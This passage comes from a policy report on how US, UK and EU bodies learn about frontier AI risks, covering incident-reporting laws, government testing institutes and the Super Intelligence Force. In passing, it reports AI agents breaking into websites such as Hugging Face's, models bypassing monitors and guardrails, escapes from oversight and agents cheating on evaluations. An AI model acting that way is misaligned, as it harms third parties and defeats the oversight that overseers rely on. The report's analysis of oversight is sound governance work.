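It is also unclear when the reporting period starts. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, notes that the Act does not define "discover". In the Hugging Face case, the period could have started with the server compromise on 5 July, the alert on 19 July or the identification of the agents on 20 July.

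The second channel, for internal use, could in principle give officials information that no outsider sees. But the developer may replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule" of its own, according to the text on the website of Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The developer also designs the assessments it summarises. Delaney and colleagues find that the California and New York laws leave developers wide discretion over what such reports contain. Two companies could send summaries that officials cannot compare. A quarterly summary could also omit the figures a watch office most needs, such as the share of computing power that goes to AI research.

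### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment of March 2026 brought it close to California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists two further differences that matter to a watch office. The New York law applies only to models that companies develop or operate at least partly in the state, and it requires developers to register and disclose corporate information, so officials would at least know whom to contact.

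New York's 72-hour deadline may achieve less than it seems to, because the state's definitions now largely follow California's. An event like the Hugging Face attack would probably not have to be reported in New York either, in which case it makes no difference that the deadline is shorter than California's 15 days. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the Act also lacks the whistleblower protection that most such rules include. Whistleblowers are among the few sources that could reveal an incident the developer decided not to count.

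Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would displace the reporting rules of all three states, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

### The European Union's wider trigger

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A model the size of Llama 3.1 would therefore fall under the European rules but not the Californian ones. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will be reached, so the Commission can learn of a model during training.

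Article 55 of the Act requires these developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a part of the Commission. Developers who sign a voluntary code of practice have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter, according to METR (2026).

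The five-day category fits the Hugging Face attack far better than anything in SB 53, but it is less clear that the duty covers a model that an American company is still testing internally. Delaney and colleagues judge that the EU framework arguably covers internal use, though less clearly than the state laws do.

Staged reporting also suits cases like Anthropic's in 2026, when the company had to withdraw much of its first explanation. The Commission's form calls for relatively little about causes at the start and leaves firm conclusions to the final report, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). It also has separate entries for the dates on which an incident began, ended and was discovered, so an official could distinguish the delay in detecting an incident from the delay in reporting it.

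Even if no incident has occurred, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer, and can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate. The table compares the European duty with the American ones.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Training, or plans to train, above 10^26 operations; very large clusters | Ongoing; quarterly under the proposed rule | Commerce Department | Defense Production Act protects business information | $10,000 or a year in prison, under the Act |
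| SB 53: incidents | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Cal OES | Exempt from the public-records law | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| SB 53: internal use | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or the developer's own reasonable schedule | Cal OES | Exempt from the public-records law | $1 million per violation |
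| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Largely as in SB 53 | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Follows California's text closely | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days under the code, by type of harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

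The penalties differ more than the deadlines. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million in the EU and $1 million for each violation in California. California's fine also applies only to large developers, so a well-funded laboratory with little revenue must report incidents but faces no fine under the Act if it fails to do so.

### What the channels have produced

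California's SB 53 took effect before its reporting system was ready, and Mondaq told company lawyers to use the contact details on the Cal OES website in the meantime. A secure portal now accepts reports from developers and members of the public, but Cal OES has not yet published how many it has received. Its first annual report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and the law requires only anonymous, aggregated information. The law covers so few developers and defines reportable incidents so narrowly that the total could well be zero, which would be very weak evidence of how safe the year was.

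Other routes have revealed more. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in the autumn as part of an investigation into its incidents, according to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments, including one on loss of control, according to Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). The allegation is unproven, but outsiders could make it only because SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety frameworks. Nobody outside Cal OES can check a confidential summary this way.

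In Europe, the known results are OpenAI's incident report on the German wiki and the Commission's first binding requests for information, which it sent in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers began. The requests may prove more useful than the report. A company chooses what to emphasise in a report it files, but the Commission can ask every developer the same questions and fine a company for an incorrect answer.

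Developers have volunteered more than American law requires. In September OpenAI published six previously undisclosed cases of AI misbehaviour and promised to report unauthorised actions and escapes from oversight, even harmless ones, at every stage from development to release (The Standard, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, 2026). A month earlier it had asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). But a company can drop a voluntary policy at any time, and its competitors need not adopt one.

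### Whether to require reports of near-misses

Most of the events in 2026 that a watch office would want to hear about caused little or no harm, so laws that require reports only when harm occurs don't cover them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents to include near-misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. It lists reasons for collecting reports that apply even when no one has been hurt, including preventing a repeat, discovering new kinds of risk, testing whether safeguards work and pricing insurance. Near-misses are more common than disasters, so officials can learn from them before the first disaster.

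The large number of such cases is also the main objection to requiring reports of them. OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had bypassed monitors or guardrails, according to an Axios report cited in Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). Most were not public and had caused no known harm. If each required a separate report, a small state office would be overwhelmed and could overlook the next incident like the Hugging Face one. The definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* makes this worse, because almost any odd behaviour "could have" led to harm. The US agencies' October definition is narrower and more practical because it requires a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk.

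Some of the disagreement is about the purpose of reports, on which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* finds no consensus. An office that responds to emergencies has good reason to treat near-misses as clutter, while one that looks for trends needs them more than anything else. A law could serve both by requiring a prompt report whenever an agent defeats a containment measure and a quarterly count, by type, of everything less serious. OpenAI's server compromise of 5 July would have required a prompt report.

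California's lawmakers have some expert support for changing the reporting duty. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), whose writers include two researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), concludes that the state needs to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. It presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. The most serious incident of the reporting duty's first year did not trigger it, so by that standard the duty needs to be fixed.

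### Several recipients, no full picture

Suppose that an AI agent being trained by a Californian company breaks into one German and one American website, without injuring anyone. The AI Office in Brussels might receive a report within five days. Cal OES and New York would probably not receive one. Federal agencies would be told if the company followed the voluntary practices of October 2026. US authorities could therefore know less about the incident than the EU, even if every office applied its own rules correctly.

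Sharing between the offices could fill some of these gaps. SB 53 allows but does not require Cal OES and the attorney general to pass incident reports to the federal government, and they must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security (text published by Counsel Stack). The EU AI Act gives California no right to see what the AI Office receives. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no existing operational criteria for deciding when an incident should go beyond national handling, and propose eight. Many other governments would have nothing to share. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which surveyed 20 countries and territories outside the United States and China, found that rules were missing more often for serious incident reporting than for any other area it examined.

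On paper, the EU's AI Office can learn the most about frontier AI, because its reporting rules have the lowest threshold and the widest range of triggers, and it can ask its own questions. But it has weaker access to internal models and lacks the intelligence on foreign developers that the US federal government can collect. The federal government has no mandatory reports of its own to compare with that intelligence.

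Pooling the reports would also take some work, because one incident might reach three offices under three definitions and with three dates, and look like three incidents. An opinion piece in Eurasia Review, *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, proposes a common record of what the agent was assigned to do, which boundary it crossed, what evidence exists, how the operator contained it and what effects followed. Adding a shared case number and the date of detection would let officials match reports without exchanging the confidential parts.

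## Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States have institutes that test AI models themselves, often before release, so the two governments do not have to rely only on what developers report about their own models. These are the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in London and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department. In June 2026 an executive order gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the job of deciding which American models qualify for early government review.

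### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates its first evaluations of frontier models to the same month. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It is not a regulator, and no law requires companies to give it their models. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work. According to the announcement, reproduced in ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*, the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and would study the most serious risks with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the national security community.

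The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government promised an additional £120 million in October 2026. That would nearly triple the institute's annual budget if spent in one year, but increase it by less than half if spread over four.

DSIT says the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and secured access agreements with the major frontier developers. Microsoft announced an agreement with the institute and an American one on the same day in May 2026, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that good tests help the company see whether its systems work as intended and stay ahead of misuse.

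The AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. This partly addresses Whittlestone and Clark's worry about a measurement body that never connects to decision-makers. The NCSC turns the institute's findings into security advice for businesses, and the public gets trend reports and results for named models. In May 2026 the institute agreed with its Australian counterpart to collaborate on evaluation methods and share research findings.

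### How a trend in cyber tests became a warning

UK AISI uses repeated tests to estimate how quickly AI models are improving at cyberattacks. Its staff give each model a set of tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website, and compare the results with the time a human expert needs. They timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. From the success rates they calculate a time horizon, here the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model of September 2025, the horizon was 16 minutes, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). They then fit an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time to estimate how long the horizon takes to double.

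In November 2025 the institute put the doubling time at eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows over a year by a factor of 2^(12/*d*):

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9

At the slower rate, a 16-minute horizon grows to 45 minutes after one year and about two hours after two. At the faster rate, it grows to 94 minutes after one year and about nine hours after two. Officials who had expected horizons to take two years to grow eightfold would have had to plan for 14 months.

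Two new models then beat both trends. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six. Mythos Preview was announced about six months after Sonnet 4.5, by which time a 16-minute horizon growing at the faster rate would have reached only about 40 minutes. The institute cannot reliably estimate the new models' horizons, because its longest task takes 12 hours and the models hardly ever fail. It also declines to say whether the results mark a faster trend or an isolated jump.

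The February revision was a useful but late warning. Officials had at most nine weeks between the revision and 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that exceeded the new estimate. The revision was also internal at first, and business leaders learned of the faster pace from a government message after UK AISI had tested Mythos Preview. By then the estimate was four months, according to a security adviser quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

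Still, the institute was right about the direction, and its estimate did not depend heavily on any one model. Leaving out any single model gave a pre-Mythos doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's tests of general software work gave 4.2 months. The Straits Times reported that governments and companies around the world took websites offline on 22 October 2026 after AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. An organisation that acted on the spring's warnings had about half a year to prepare for such an event.

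The institute does not claim to have forecast any of this, and it calls the curve "an imperfect model" rather than a prediction. That seems the right way to use such a number, since a shorter doubling time is a good reason to prepare sooner but doesn't reliably show which month a particular capability will arrive.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The American centre has had three names in three years. It began as the AI Safety Institute, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* traces to President Biden's 2023 executive order. In 2024 it announced testing partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commerce Department relaunched it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a statement quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained of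 "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The centre took its present name, CAISSI, in the autumn of 2026, when the government switched to the term "super intelligence".

The relaunched centre went on testing, although many had expected it to give up safety work and promote the industry instead. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and disclosed that it had renegotiated its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new administration's priorities. It then had agreements with five companies, but not with Meta, which also trains frontier models.

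The agreements let the centre evaluate models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. UK AISI's figure of 30 counts models rather than evaluations, so the two figures do not show which body is more active. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so the centre can test what a thief or a careless insider could do with a model, as well as whether its refusals work. Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some of the testing can happen in classified settings.

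The mandate of NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is in some ways closer than UK AISI's to that of a watch office. Its duties include assessing the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. It has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and needed no permission because Z.ai had published the weights. Its duties also cover "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The duty to guard against such regulation might make the centre somewhat reluctant to publish alarming results about an American model, although nothing on the public record shows that it has withheld any.

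The centre's resources and leadership are less settled than the British institute's. Axios reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was pushed out as director after four days, before Chris Fall took over. When the Commerce Department relaunched the centre, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change but asked lawmakers to give the centre enough resources and authority. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that no federal institution yet has the flexibility, scale and technical depth for the work, and treats CAISI's expertise as a base for a national laboratory. Bills in Congress would write the centre into law. Until one passes, a Commerce secretary can change the centre's purpose again, as happened in 2025.

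### The June 2026 order and the National Security Agency

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. An early draft would have made government review of new models mandatory, and a later one asked for 90 days of access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The signed version is voluntary and asks for 30 days at most. Section 3 of the text, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works roughly like this:

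1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities, in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
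4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The section ends by ruling out any reading of it that would create a licence or a permit for new models.

The wording limits what the government will see. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer that offers three days stays within the framework. Only cyber capability makes a model "covered", so a model that could speed up AI research or help to design a pathogen would not qualify unless it was also good at breaking into computers. The second step is more promising because it applies to models under development. A company could bring the NSA a model months before launch, and the government would then learn of an internal system long before the 30 days began, but only if the company approached the agency first.

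CAISI has only a consulting role under the order, through NIST's director. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the scheme might build on the centre's existing evaluations because the centre has so much technical expertise. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves the resources for developing the benchmark unclear.

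The NSA's AI office is the Super Intelligence Security Center, formerly the AI Security Center. It is part of the agency's centre for working with industry on cybersecurity. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directed the NSA, through this office, and three other parts of government to help companies secure their data centres and AI technology. The Congressional Research Service says this help could include information sharing, joint testing and technical support. The office also co-wrote the October 2026 practices on control incidents (NSA, 2026).

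The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August, but officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In June the administration had responded to the complaint that it was interfering too much. It said "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models" and that such oversight would chill free speech and innovation, according to PBS.

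In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect, but objects that the secrecy extends much further. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives its auditors no role, so researchers and smaller companies cannot know where the threshold lies or whether the NSA applies it evenly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearances check the work, while the agencies keep the final decision.

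The comparison with Britain supports this second criticism. UK AISI publishes the limits of its tests along with the results, so outsiders can see, for instance, that its long-task estimates rest on six tasks. Nobody outside the government can judge a classified threshold this way. The government has good reasons to hide the test questions, but it is much harder to see why it should hide the number of models tested or the names of participating companies.

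| | UK AISI | CAISSI | NSA, under the June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Defense Department |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with the major developers | Voluntary agreements with five developers (May 2026) | Voluntary; up to 30 days before trusted partners |
| Main subjects | Cyber, biology and chemistry, oversight of AI systems | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; foreign models | Cyber |
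| Activity so far | More than 30 models | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | Not public |
| What outsiders see | Trend reports, results for named models, methods | Some evaluations, including of Chinese models | The order, but not the benchmark or the framework |

### What testing leaves out

Testers see an American model before release only if its developer agrees, though that agreement may not be entirely voluntary. OpenAI narrowed its GPT-5.6 launch at the government's request, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Defense Department had also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a decision the company is fighting in court. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute fears that the government could use its say over early access against companies it is in conflict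 with, according to Tom's Hardware. Such pressure may lead more companies to agree to testing. It also gives a developer a reason to offer its model late, or for a short time, if it expects a striking test result to prevent a launch. The Congressional Research Service lists the effect on industry compliance as an issue Congress might consider.

A test also covers only one version of a model. After UK AISI published its first results for Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave it a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. This version became the first to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must attack over many steps. It solved one range in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. The institute concluded that capability can jump without a new release. The institutes' best answer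 is repeated access, which the American agreements allow by covering models both before and after release, but they still depend on developers to tell them when a better version exists.

Some test conditions understate what models can do, and others may overstate it. UK AISI caps each task in its main suite at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this understates their abilities. On its cyber ranges it allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. But the ranges are small networks with no defenders, and the model starts with a foothold inside, so a model that takes over such a network might fail against a well-run bank. The institute says its evidence does not show how these abilities translate to defended, real-world systems, and it is adding active defences to its tests. AI agents also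 sometimes cheat on evaluations, a problem that CAISI's research blog has discussed.

Better model tests would not reveal what happens inside the company. A government tester who ran OpenAI's models in a well-built sandbox could have learned that they were able to carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not that OpenAI's own sandbox had leaks or how its staff would respond to alerts. A model's score for AI research ability also does not show how much of its research a company has handed to AI.

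The institutes know less about training runs, because there is no finished model to test and neither institute can require a developer to announce a run. In the United States, the NSA's centre may learn a good deal about the security of model weights by helping companies to protect their data centres. But officials who help at a company's invitation will see only what it shows them, which is less than an inspector could ask for.

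The British government has now funded some of the missing work separately. Its October 2026 budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, and £70 million for a centre at the NCSC to find weaknesses in the country's computer systems, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The new unit will need others to report incidents to it. UK AISI's agreements give the institute models to test but do not require companies to report incidents, such as one of their agents breaking into a website.

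## The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced in a social media post on 4 October 2026, is the closest thing the United States has to a central AI office. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it and leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. The group reports to the President and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

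The post gave the Force two jobs. One is to coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI. The other is to coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and providers of critical infrastructure such as banks and power companies (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Neither job is to watch AI development.

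The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). By the end of that period, it should have examined the risks and opportunities of AI and recommended what part the federal government should play in regulating it (RedState, 2026, *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*). The deadline is 12 February 2027 if counted from the charter, or 1 February if counted from the announcement. The later date is probably right, since Ekonomist's *ABD'de bankalar ve enerji şirketlerine "yapay zeka saldırısını bildir" çağrısı* also counts from 15 October.

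At the same meeting, the Force commissioned a separate report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The council will examine three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and "model control and ...". The third could well include control incidents. A watch office would also need to follow computing power, the automation of AI research and foreign progress, none of which is a separate area in the report. Participants did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg.

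### A coordinator with borrowed powers

Trump did not say in his post what authority or oversight duties the Force would have, as El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* pointed out the next day. No statute created it, so a president can dissolve it without legislation. No public account of the charter mentions permanent staff, a budget or a power to demand information from companies. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* calls it a group of advisers.

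Some members of the Force have powers of their own. The FTC can order companies to file reports about their business even when it suspects no violation. If it ordered every frontier developer to report when each control incident happened and when the company found it, the government could get much of the information that a mandatory reporting law would provide. Confidentiality rules would limit what the FTC could share, and the commission, not the Force, would decide whether to issue the order. The Commerce Secretary, whose department includes the testers at CAISSI, attended the November meeting but is not one of the four leaders.

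In an interview on 12 October, Kupor said the government was "not just going to sit around and wait" for companies to report on their own work, according to MeriTalk. He suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards, while officials could still check compliance and take enforcement action. He did not say who would do the checking, which matters because the Force has no known inspectors or analysts of its own.

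So far, the Force mainly coordinates. The closest it has come to the work of a watch office was at a meeting with AI companies on 3 December, where officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Somebody in government had evidently learned of the discoveries and judged how serious they were, which covers the first two levels of Endsley's model and perhaps the third. It is unclear from the public account which agency did this. It could have been the NSA, which has long employed cryptographers, and the Force may only have passed on the assessment.

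The Force's leaders can reach the President, but they depend on other agencies and on the companies for nearly everything they know. Whittlestone and Clark worried about roughly the opposite problem, a measurement body cut off from decision-makers.

### The White House Accord

The companies' commitments come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed with Trump on 29 September, shortly before the Force was created. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISSI, did not sign. Trump has called the Accord "morally binding", but it does not appear to be legally binding, and El Cronista noted in early October that no published document gave the Force a role in enforcing it. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, now run a working group on the Accord.

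iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) lists four commitments. The companies will put in place internal controls to monitor what their models can do, form internal teams for the work, cooperate with independent outside auditors and set up an independent committee to oversee the teams. They also promised to work to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in the words quoted by Hindustan Times. None of these is a promise to tell the government when something goes wrong.

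The Accord's general promises acquired dates at the December meeting, which all six signatories attended (xAI under the name of its parent company, SpaceX).

| What the companies will do | By | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
| Announce a process for internal controls that monitor models' alignment, so that they do not enter systems unexpectedly | 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
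| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | Committed |
| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance with the Accord | 31 January 2027 | "Will aim to" |

The companies had four weeks to hire an auditor, and an auditor who starts at the end of December will have worked for about six weeks when the Force's 120 days end. The recommendations will therefore rest on very little evidence about whether the audits work. The minimum standards are also internal to each company. Clayton is working with the signatories on common industry standards, but until those exist, two companies could comply with the Accord while watching for quite different things.

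Still, the Accord could speed up detection. Slow detection caused most of the delay before the Philadelphia police heard about the false tip from Anthropic's model. A good internal team might have found the tip within hours, and an auditor could have asked why the company's monitors had missed it. Reducing the time the company then took to tell the police would require a reporting rule, which the Accord does not contain.

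### From a warning to a reporting process

The Force demanded incident reports before it had a process for receiving them. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent visa applications to the State Department, the Force's four leaders told AI companies to disclose such incidents at once and said they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Kupor also said in his interview that developers must notify the government when problems arise. No federal law requires a developer to report a control incident as such, and the Force did not specify what would happen to a company that failed to report one.

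Michael was assigned to design the reporting process. According to Stan, it should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. This list is broader than the definition of a control incident that NIST, the NSA and CISA published the day after the charter. That definition excludes what an agent does on a hostile outsider's orders. If Michael keeps the broader list, developers won't need to know who was to blame before they report an incident.

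The agencies' ten voluntary practices had a longer history than the Force. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST presented them as progress on a recommendation in the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, and that they built on a workshop NIST held in May 2026. The last three practices in NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) cover reporting and are titled "Coordinate with Affected Parties", "Notify Government" and "Share Information Publicly".

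Suppose a developer finds that an agent under test has entered a hospital's billing system. If the developer follows the practices, it stops the agent and preserves the model's weights and the test environment as far as investigators need them. It contacts the hospital and makes any legally required report to CISA. It then voluntarily sends the AI-specific details to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. Where appropriate, it also publishes details as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Before running the agent again, the developer checks that its monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work.

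The three agencies do not name the Force as a recipient in this sequence, so it would learn of the break-in only if one of them passed the report on. That may not matter if they do so quickly. Four busy officials would be the wrong people to send a technical report to at night, and CAISSI and the NSA have people who can interpret one. But a developer that had just read the Force's warning about delay might reasonably wonder whether reporting to CAISSI would satisfy the Force.

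Under the practices, each developer should also set its own criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses. NIST lists incident severity scores among the areas for future work. Until there is a common scale, one company's "moderate" incident may be another's "severe" one, and officials will have to read every report to decide which are urgent.

On 12 November Michael told the Force that he was making progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. The standards do not appear in CNA's summary of the December meeting. Two months after the Force first demanded immediate disclosure, the public record still showed no common form, deadline or single point of contact for such reports.

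### Whom the November advice protects

At the November meeting, the Force also advised federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, so that fear of punishment would not stop companies from sharing what they knew. News reports disagree about which companies the limit would cover.

Bloomberg's account, relayed in Arabic by Shorouk News in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, presents the advice as a way to get AI companies to report serious incidents. Marchive (2026), in *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix*, goes further, saying the Force wants regulators to be lenient with AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. According to Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, the liability relief is for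 companies that suffer an attack because AI overwhelms their defences.

Geller is very probably right. He quotes the Force as referring to "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", which describes a defender whose security has fallen behind. It would be an odd way to describe a developer whose agent broke into someone else's computers. American regulators often ask whether a company's security was reasonable. The Force seems to mean that defences which met that test a year ago may now fail against an attacker with AI, and that regulators should take this into account.

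CNA's report, which relies on a statement from an administration spokesperson, supports this reading. It separates Michael's standards for AI developers from the options for protecting critical infrastructure providers from legal consequences. Even the unnamed official in Bloomberg's account said that the standards agencies use to take action over cyber incidents might be out of date, and that remark fits the victims of attacks better than the developers responsible for them.

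The accounts overlap in one respect, because an AI company can also be a victim. If intruders used AI to steal a developer's model weights, the advice could cover the developer. But in a case like the July attack, regulators who followed the advice would treat Hugging Face leniently and could still pursue OpenAI.

Protecting victims is worthwhile for a watch office because their reports, like Hugging Face's in July, provide evidence independent of the developer. But the protection is limited, since advice to federal agencies does not bind state attorneys general or stop customers from suing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which offers firmer protection, was due to expire in December 2026. It shields companies from claims that they broke wiretapping or surveillance rules by monitoring their networks for threats, and CNA reports that industry sees it as central to collective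 defence.

Developers have been warned about late reports, but the government has made no known promise about how it will treat prompt ones. A company that finds an embarrassing incident in its old records could face legal action for reporting it, but withholding it risks the Force's displeasure.

### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department has its own Super Intelligence Task Force. A memorandum of 13 October established it and the department announced it on 5 November, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force organises the department's criminal and civil enforcement work on AI, keeps its offices from interfering with one another's work, recommends enforcement priorities and advises on legislation. It is also the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. The Attorney General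 or his designees lead it, and its members include representatives of the FBI and the department's National Security Division.

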